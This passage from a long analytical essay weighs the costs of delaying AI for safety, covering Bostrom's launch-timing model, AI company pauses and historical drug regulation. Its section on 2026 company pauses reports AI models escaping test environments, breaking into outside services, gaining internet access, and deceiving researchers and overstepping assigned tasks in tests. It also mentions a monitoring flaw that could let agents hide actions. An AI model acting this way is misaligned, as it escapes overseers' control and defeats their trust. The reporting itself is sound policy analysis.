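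The model also assumes that the catastrophe risk ends when the takeoff period does, and that inspectors can measure hazard and tell safety research from capability research. That distinction is hard to draw in practice. For example, research that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

### The cost of delay in lives

Counting only lost services leaves out deaths, which many people would consider the main harm of waiting. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence stopped all deaths on the day it arrived, each year of benefit delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. At today's death rate, a ten-year delay would mean about 620 million more deaths, and a delay from 2050 to 2100 about 3.1 billion.

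These totals are probably too high, because superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to everyone, some people would still die in accidents and wars, and weaker AI might provide some of the cures during the delay. As a rule of thumb, though, they imply that if a failed launch would kill everyone, a one-year delay saves lives on balance when it lowers the chance of failure by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

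The AI Futures Project's guess easily meets that test, because the risk falls by 35 points, from 75 to 40 percent. That cuts the total hazard by about 63 percent, from 1.39 to 0.51. The same proportional cut would lower a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent, which would still save four times as many lives as would be lost to the delay. It would lower a 1 percent risk to about 0.4 percent, and then slightly more lives would be lost to the delay than saved. On this count, people who think the risk is tiny, or that a year of research would hardly change it, should oppose even a short delay, while most others should accept one.

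### Bostrom's threshold for launching at all

Bostrom counts years of life rather than lives. Counting lives would treat a death at 20 and a death at 90 as equal losses. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and he considers only people alive today.

Without superintelligence, these people have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

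(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the probability *x* that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom compares launching to risky surgery for a patient with an otherwise fatal disease.

The threshold is much lower under less generous assumptions. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today. Discounting future years also lowers the threshold. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, life several centuries from now gets almost no weight, and the threshold with a 1,400-year life falls from 97 to 44 percent.

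### The best time to launch

The more useful version of the model includes the option to delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk, as well as the options to launch now or never. Each extra year of delay makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *g* the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. The gain from waiting a little longer equals the loss when the risk of a failed launch has fallen to:

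(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *g*)

Waiting raises life expectancy until the risk falls to this level, and people should launch then. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its current value each year (*g* = 0.105), the launch threshold is 19 percent, and a risk that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years to reach it. The table applies the same rule to other risk levels and rates of progress that Bostrom considers.

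| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

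The delays are longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress. Very fast progress soon makes the risk acceptable. When there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little, so people may as well launch at once unless the risk is extremely high. With no progress and a risk above 97 percent, they should never launch. Delays of 50 years appear only under the model's most extreme assumptions. For example, a starting risk of 99 percent that falls by 0.1 percent a year would justify waiting 58 years.

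Other assumptions move these dates by a few years. In the case with a 50 percent risk falling 10 percent a year, discounting the future at 3 percent lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom adds that many people would value ten extra years more if they otherwise had 30 years to live than if they had 1,390. This makes them more cautious and lengthens the wait again.

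The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner. The argument weakens if one thinks a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, since an early launch then mainly endangers the young. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because hospital patients over 80 are very reluctant to give up remaining time for better health.

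The simple model is biased towards launching too early because it assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 per year. That rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies that 2.5 percent of people die in the first year. The true figure is about 0.75 percent, because most deaths among people now alive are decades away. Using the true rate in the formula lowers the launch threshold in the 50 percent case from 19 to 6 percent and lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The right answer for that case is between the two results, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages. The delays in the table are therefore probably too short, especially those of a few years.

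### Why a late pause may be better

The rate of safety progress is unlikely to stay constant. Bostrom expects moderate progress before developers have a system that is ready to launch, because safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once the system exists, they can test it, watch how it fails and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He therefore assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for another year or so, several years at roughly the earlier moderate rate, and very slow progress after that.

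In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year during the burst, then 25 percent, then 5 or 10 percent, and finally 2 percent. Under the launch formula, waiting is worthwhile at the 70 percent rate until the risk drops to about 2 percent. That threshold rises to 8 percent when the rate slows to 25 percent a year, to 32 percent at a rate of 5 percent, and to 54 percent at a rate of 2 percent. The formula therefore favours a short pause, in which people wait through the fast progress and then, in most cases, launch.

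Suppose the burst lasts three months, the next stage lasts a year, and a finished system starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. After 15 months the risk is 28 percent. If further work then cuts the remaining risk by 5 percent a year, people should launch. If it cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, they should wait almost four more years, until the risk reaches 19 percent. In the 5 percent case, a system that started with a 15 percent risk would also justify a pause of about 15 months. So someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 may think that decades of earlier research will have made it much safer, but could still want about the same pause as someone who expects it in 2030.

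Bostrom finds that if people could also choose how fast to develop the system, in many scenarios they should hurry to reach the burst of safety progress and pause there, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Following this advice would mean developing the system sooner and delaying only its release. He acknowledges that no single date is best when tests can reveal how dangerous a system is. In a version of the model with imperfect tests, people launch within a year or two if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

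Gan's results seem to support the opposite conclusion. In that model, a 12-month pause for safety research works best when it begins at the start of the takeoff period, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A later start is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. If both are true, starting around month nine is best and improves the result by about three percentage points.

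Part of the difference comes from the definition of "early". Gan's takeoff period starts when AI can already automate coding, which is late in the history of AI. The rest is a real disagreement about how dangerous it is to have a powerful system. Bostrom's pause comes after the system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, and his main model adds no risk from keeping it in the laboratory. In Gan's model, a dangerous system poses a risk every month it exists. Near the end of the takeoff period, this risk outweighs the benefit of anything researchers could learn during a pause. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile after month 15.9. The case for a late pause therefore depends on whether developers can contain the system during it.

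Bostrom warns that an early pause might convince people that pausing is pointless, so that they refuse to do it again when it would help. One critic replied that this objection might have been fair in 2023 but is much weaker in 2026. A pause also risks creating a compute overhang.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most common objection is that the model gives no weight to future people, who would never be born if everyone died. Several critics think this assumption predetermines the answer, because large risks will naturally look worthwhile in a model that counts only present people and assumes they could gain centuries of life. They add that people now alive care about more than their own lifespans, and that many want their children to thrive and humanity to continue.

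Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the narrow view as a complete ethics. He explores its implications because it could be one part of a broader view. He points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. He also thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because some people would wait for the sake of their grandchildren while others would hurry for the sake of their parents.

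This justifies the exercise but not its use as a guide to policy, because even a little concern for future generations changes the result a great deal. One critic reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, that sacrifice would allow a wait of almost 20 years instead of 9.4 and lower the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

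Under the formula, lengthening the 1,400-year lifespan, which critics have also called arbitrary, hardly changes the launch threshold, because a failed launch then forfeits more potential years of life too. Assuming a million years shortens the 9.4-year wait only to 9.1 years, although one critic suggested it would make the model recommend an immediate launch in nearly every case. Shorter lifespans matter more. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the same case would justify waiting about 19 years.

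A related worry is that only a few people would receive the treatments. If a tenth of the population gained 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years, and the go or no-go threshold would fall from 97 to 77 percent. Some critics also fear outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using AI to permanently dominate everyone else. The main calculation omits such outcomes, and including them would favour waiting if safety research made them less likely.

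Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of doom to mean the expected share of people who die. Under that definition, the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to a choice in which 97 percent of people certainly die and the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second choice monstrous, but the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

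Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models account for more of what people care about. He also thinks killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but it would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives.

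The critic replied that the later models have the same problem with a smaller number. If the best launch still carries a 19 percent risk, then in the model it is equivalent to killing 19 percent of people so that the rest can live much longer. This seems to describe the arithmetic correctly. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing may still be sound, but it isn't part of the model, and a company that knowingly launches such a system may be doing more than allowing technology to advance.

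Some readers doubt that superintelligence is the only way to extend life, and point to ordinary research on ageing, narrower AI systems, and cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. His critics respond that he should have estimated how likely this is and included it in the main results. They have a point, because the possibility of other treatments makes waiting less harmful in every cell of the table. But research on ageing has made slow progress so far, and few people choose cryonics.

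Another reader suspected that the model could lead to endless delay. If it gives a three-year delay today, it might give another three years when people run it again in 2029. This would not happen as long as safety research keeps making progress, because the rule sets a level of risk rather than a length of time, and each year of progress brings the risk closer to that level.

### When future people count

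*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers the same question from the opposite moral starting point, giving future lives the same weight as present ones. The universe could support enormous numbers of people for billions of years, so any delay in developing the necessary technology prevents a vast number of possible lives. One might expect someone with this view to want technology as fast as possible.

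In earlier work, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. By that measure, a 50-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.000005 percentage points. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes the earlier result as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

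The two papers reach different results because their calculations include different people, so they do not contradict each other. To be worthwhile for someone who counts only people alive today, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by roughly three quarters of a percentage point, compared with about a ten-millionth of a percentage point for someone who counts all future lives equally. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore still disagree about how long to wait.

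The 2003 argument still doesn't show that a long delay is wise. A delay has to lower the total risk of extinction, including the risk from other dangers that superintelligence might have prevented. A treaty that held AI back for 50 years could fail this test if it lowered the risk from AI only slightly and left the world exposed to those other dangers. But the argument does rule out rejecting such a treaty merely because 50 years is a long time.

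### Delaying adoption instead

In all these models, the delay applies to a single event, either the development of a powerful system or its launch. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study a more gradual choice, in which the technology already exists and different parts of the economy adopt it over time. Society does not know at first how much harm misuse could do, but learns more as the years pass.

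In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, once people have more reason to think it is safe. The best pace can even be slower for a more productive technology, if its potential harm grows with its productivity. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the harm. This kind of policy need not cause any capability delay, and its benefit delay can be short in uses where little can go wrong.

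The result depends on people learning about harms while they wait. Joshua Gans, another economist, has argued that people often learn by using the technology, so slow adoption also slows the discovery of its problems. He finds that faster adoption can then be better, particularly if it is easy to reverse. Adopting a chatbot that gives bad advice is probably easy to reverse, but the loss of control in Gan's model or the universal death in Bostrom's would not be.

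## Delays recorded at AI companies and under AI law

Safety measures have so far delayed work at AI companies by days or weeks. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily paused some training after their models took unauthorised actions during tests, and OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release. The main AI safety laws in the United States require testing and disclosure, and people disagree about how much these requirements slow companies down.

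### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and wrote new rules for keeping models under control.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and a scoring system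 rewards good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs continued so that staff could check the new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28. The run was still on hold on August 18, so the hold lasted at least ten days, or about six weeks if it began right after the July attack. At the start of September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

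OpenAI also delayed Astra, its next flagship model, which played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing a model's release because of cyber risks. Astra came out on September 3, less than four weeks after OpenAI reached its August 7 conclusion. The original release date was never clear, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

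Some safety measures continue to use resources after a pause ends. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its models' reasoning and actions, and estimates that they add roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the work they monitor. If that overhead applied to all of a developer's compute, about 83 percent would remain for other work. At the 2024 growth rates, the formula for a one-off cut gives a delay of about 26 days. The actual delay should be shorter, because the monitors cover only part of OpenAI's work.

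The two-week figure probably understates how much the new rules delayed OpenAI. The company says that meeting its security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't say how long those delays were. On August 18, staff still had to move a significant share of Astra's training and testing to more secure systems.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI did not announce this until October 23.

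During the pause in training, the company tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services. Staff fixed the flaws and cut the models off from the internet before training resumed.

Eleven days may not have been long enough to find every weakness. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two evaluators had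 not verified the fixes.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the skill that made the upgrade valuable was closely related to its unsafe behavior.

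OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts this at nearly two months after the cancellation. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days past the planned October release for a better Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned.

Those numbers probably overstate the loss to customers, because GPT-6 Astra remained available throughout. The successor also costs 20 percent less to use, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and it may be better than the cancelled model would have been. OpenAI did not withhold the whole GPT-6.1 generation, since Artificial Analysis lists a price for the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

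### Other companies and an earlier case

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to disclose such a pause.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios notes. Six months later it paused some training anyway. Written commitments may therefore be a poor guide to how much delay a company will accept, at least just after an embarrassing incident.

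In September 2026, the news outlet ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

OpenAI planned to release a model in the summer of 2025 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run it. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release twice within four weeks, the second time for extra safety tests. A company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so safety problems found after release are harder to fix than they are in a model on the company's own servers. OpenAI released the model in early August, less than a month after announcing the indefinite delay.

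| Company and date | What it held up | Length | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August 2025 | Release of an open-weight model, after the second postponement | Less than a month | Benefit |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Capability |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Ten days to about six weeks | Capability |
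| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Capability |
| OpenAI, August–September 2026 | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Probably less than a month | Benefit |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Capability |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | An upgrade to GPT-6 Astra | 17 to 47 days | Benefit |

Nearly all of these delay lengths come from the companies themselves, which have reason to overstate them to look responsible to regulators and to understate them to reassure investors. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public.

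The table also leaves out unannounced delays. A company that spends an extra week on tests has little reason to publish that, and a team that drops a risky project may leave no record. Pauses after a public scandal are the easiest to count, and they may be longer than usual.

### Whether the pauses slowed measured progress

Any effect of OpenAI's two training pauses might show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale so that people can compare models released years apart. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, or about 1.25 points a month. If OpenAI permanently lost all 25 days of the pauses, its models would score about one point lower than they otherwise would have.

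The index is not precise enough to detect a gap of that size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to five and a half months of progress. A model with a similar interval would have to score about 4.4 points below the trend, equal to three and a half months of progress, before its interval excluded the trend.

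Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 points, while another Epoch AI page from September gives it 167. The difference corresponds to about 24 days of progress, almost exactly the length of OpenAI's two pauses. Averaging over many models would reduce the error, but only a few models a year set a new record.

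Another difficulty is that the index trend follows the best model from any company. If one developer pauses for a month and a rival releases a better model during the pause, the trend continues as before. Google, for instance, released two new Gemini 4 models in the autumn.

Results from November show no sign that the companies that paused fell behind. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). On a separate index, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above it and ahead of Google's best model. Anthropic's gains also look large. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a coding benchmark, up from 56.3 for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

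These gains rule out a lasting collapse in progress, but not a delay of a few weeks. Without the pauses, both companies might have released the same models in October. But the pauses might instead have set them back very little, because researchers could test ideas on smaller runs in the meantime and the chips were still available when training resumed.

A small difference on an index may not matter much to users. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One more point on the index would probably not have changed that.

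If pauses like these became routine and every leading developer lost 25 days a year without making them up, progress would run at 93 percent of its normal pace. That would delay a 2030 arrival of transformative AI by less than three months and a 2050 arrival by about 20 months. Developers would have to lose about 250 days a year to delay a 2050 arrival until 2100.

Future pauses could be much longer. The pauses of 2026 ended when engineers had fixed particular security flaws, which they can often do in weeks. But a developer that found its model was hiding its real goals might have no fix available.

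### What testing and disclosure cost

Most of the debate about AI safety law has been about its cost. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) argues that safety testing costs too little compared with training to slow innovation. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Scott Alexander, 2025) makes a similar argument with numerical estimates.

Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, all of which focus on the largest AI companies. A company must publish the rules its models are supposed to follow, write and disclose a safety policy, and not punish employees who report violations. It must also test whether its models could help cause mass casualties, for example by hacking critical infrastructure or creating biological weapons, and tell the government if they could.

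He based his estimate of the testing cost on two nonprofits that already do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, which he guessed spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. Large companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested multiplying by ten, which gave his estimate of 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of proposals, which he expected to include outside audits and technology that reports chips' locations.

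Adding 2 percent to the cost of training would cause a delay of about three days, according to the formula for a one-off cut in compute, because the same budget would buy about 2 percent less compute. Alexander's own rule of thumb, which equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, gives a delay of three to six days.

Alexander also considered the possibility that his estimate was badly wrong. If a measure actually added 10 percent to the cost of training, the delay would be about two weeks. Ten such measures would double the cost, and having half as much compute would mean a delay of about three months. He mostly answered such worries by arguing that American chip exports to China would matter far more, but that concerns who wins the race and doesn't change how long the measures would delay the technology.

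Some of Alexander's readers thought his estimate for future rules was too low. One objected that tracking the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed out that safety advocates often ask for a cap on the compute in a training run, which restricts a company more as its stock of chips grows. A third reader said that the leading companies already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, the laws add very little, which suggests that his estimate for current laws is too high.

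### Krishnan's objection and Alexander's answer

In his reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), the essayist Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but thought that a budget was the wrong way to measure the burden. The 1 percent figure holds only if a company can keep safety evaluation separate from its other work, and Krishnan doubted that any organisation can. Engineers have to wait for approvals and attend extra meetings, so they try fewer ideas in a month.

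His main example was Facebook, where he said about 2,000 of the 80,000 employees work in the legal department. He thought this 2.5 percent of the staff slowed the business by far more than 2.5 percent, though he accepted that they probably prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also worried that compliance work might put off the young researchers whom AI companies most want to hire, but one reader who knew many such researchers said most of them wanted developers to be careful.

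Alexander answered that Krishnan was counting the same cost twice. Alexander had put testing alone at 0.1 percent, then multiplied that by ten to cover complexity, staffing and delay. Krishnan replied that they meant different things. He was willing to accept 1 to 2 percent as an insider's view of the extra cost, but he saw friction as a limit on how fast an organisation can move, which need not grow in proportion to spending.

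Alexander is right about the double counting, but his factor of ten comes from a few informal conversations. Krishnan doesn't estimate how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down, and he concedes that most current proposals don't yet seem to cause the kind of harm he fears. Neither measured how long anything took at an AI company before and after a safety rule was introduced.

The main disagreement is about time, and even an inexpensive test can cause a long delay if other work has to wait for it. If a law requires a two-week test before each release and the company trains its next model during the test, every model reaches the public two weeks late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. If the next training run has to wait until the test is over, a company that trains four models a year loses eight weeks of development every year. That would delay transformative AI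 by about six and a half months if it would otherwise arrive in 2030, and by about four years if it would otherwise arrive in 2050.

The laws Alexander described mostly resemble the first arrangement. OpenAI's rules from August 2026 are closer to the second, because the company wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended before going ahead with its largest run. Krishnan's concern therefore applies more strongly to rules on training than to disclosure laws.

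Alexander's estimate also accounts for running tests but not for failing them. The pauses of 2026 suggest that failing causes a much longer delay. One percent of a year's progress is less than four days, but OpenAI stopped important training for a total of 25 days and gave up a planned release. OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring overhead can't be compared directly with Alexander's figure because it applies only to the monitored work. If that work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the overhead would be 2 percent of the total.

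Early rules could also affect how severe later ones are. Alexander argued that governments overreact after a disaster, as they did with aviation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so a light testing law that prevented a disaster might save time overall. Krishnan also cited aviation after 2001, along with banking after 2008, but he thinks that regulation rarely shrinks and that a modest law creates an apparatus that then expands. If so, the first few days of delay could grow into a much longer one.

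### Late launches and laws that are not about AI safety

The best-known delays to AI products in the European Union came from privacy and competition law. Italy's privacy regulator caused OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in spring 2023. In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish privacy regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. The assistant launched about nine months later. Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones.

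These three disputes delayed benefits for people in particular places, and they show how long a regional dispute can keep a finished product from its users. It would be a mistake to count the delays against AI safety policy. The underlying models already existed, people elsewhere were using them, and none of the disputes stopped the companies from training better ones.

Alexander makes a similar distinction between American laws. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, an anti-discrimination law, schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI must assess its effects every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He thinks these duties could discourage many small organisations from using AI at all, while the safety laws apply to a few very large companies that can easily afford to comply. If he is right, rules on fairness and privacy may delay the benefits of AI for hospital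 patients more than rules against catastrophe do.

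## Delays caused by safety rules in medicine, nuclear power and other technologies

Safety rules have sometimes helped delay a technology for decades, but mostly in particular countries and where the technology was also expensive or hard to perfect. In the best-studied case, US drug approval after 1962, Americans typically waited about two years longer than Britons for a new medicine. Most of these rules restricted the sale or use of something that already existed, so they are better evidence of how rules delay a technology's benefits than of how they delay its development.

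### American drug approval after 1962

From 1938, a company had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it, but it could go ahead if the agency did not object by a deadline. In the early 1960s, doctors traced severe birth defects in Europe to thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had kept off the American market. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over human trials, and removed the deadline.

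Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs the 1962 amendments kept off the market. Companies introduced 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active compound that nobody had sold before) per year in 1951–62, but only 16.1 per year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman used data from 1948–62 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

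Peltzman tested whether the missing drugs were mostly useless ones, using hospital purchases, state lists of approved drugs and the American Medical Association's evaluations. The association's evaluations gave the law some support, since they cast doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Even so, Peltzman calculated that patients lost more by missing out on good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. He estimated that the net harm was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

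Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman's method counts every change after 1962 as an effect of regulation. Chemists may have already made the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required, and better methods of testing for harm would have raised costs anyway.

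Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a control. British companies had access to the same science and had lived through thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. Assuming that the British decline reflected everything except regulation, they found that the 1962 amendments multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise in cost.

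This estimate is probably too low. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies designed many drugs with the American market in mind, so American rules also raised their research costs. A strict rule in one large market can therefore slow development in countries without it.

The best evidence of delay in years is the gap between the dates when the same drug became available in the United States and Britain. *The drug lag* (1989) put the American lag behind Britain at 1.9 years, both in 1978–82 and in 1983–87. Across 1977–87, the gap ranged by drug type from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs. FDA paperwork could account for much of this. Grabowski and colleagues report that average approval times rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, though they call the data crude.

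According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. But new managers in one FDA division later helped clear the backlog, so the law alone does not explain the ten-year gap.

The American lag has since reversed. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the drop to the law and its renewal. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* examined 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved in 2014–18. Companies sent 70 percent of them to the FDA first, and its median review took 9.6 months. *Regulatory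 policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* found that the FDA was the first to approve 86 percent of the new medicines in the sample.

The FDA still requires proof that drugs work, so slow reviewing probably caused much of the old lag. However, a comparison between countries does not measure delays that they all impose. Britain adopted similar requirements in 1971, and the years that companies everywhere now spend on trials are not counted in the lag.

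Faster approval also had drawbacks. *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that companies withdrew a higher share of drugs for safety reasons after the 1992 law, although the size of the increase depends on the years compared. Faster approval can still be well worth it in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

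### Rules that stopped research

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer might escape. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than the biologists had feared.

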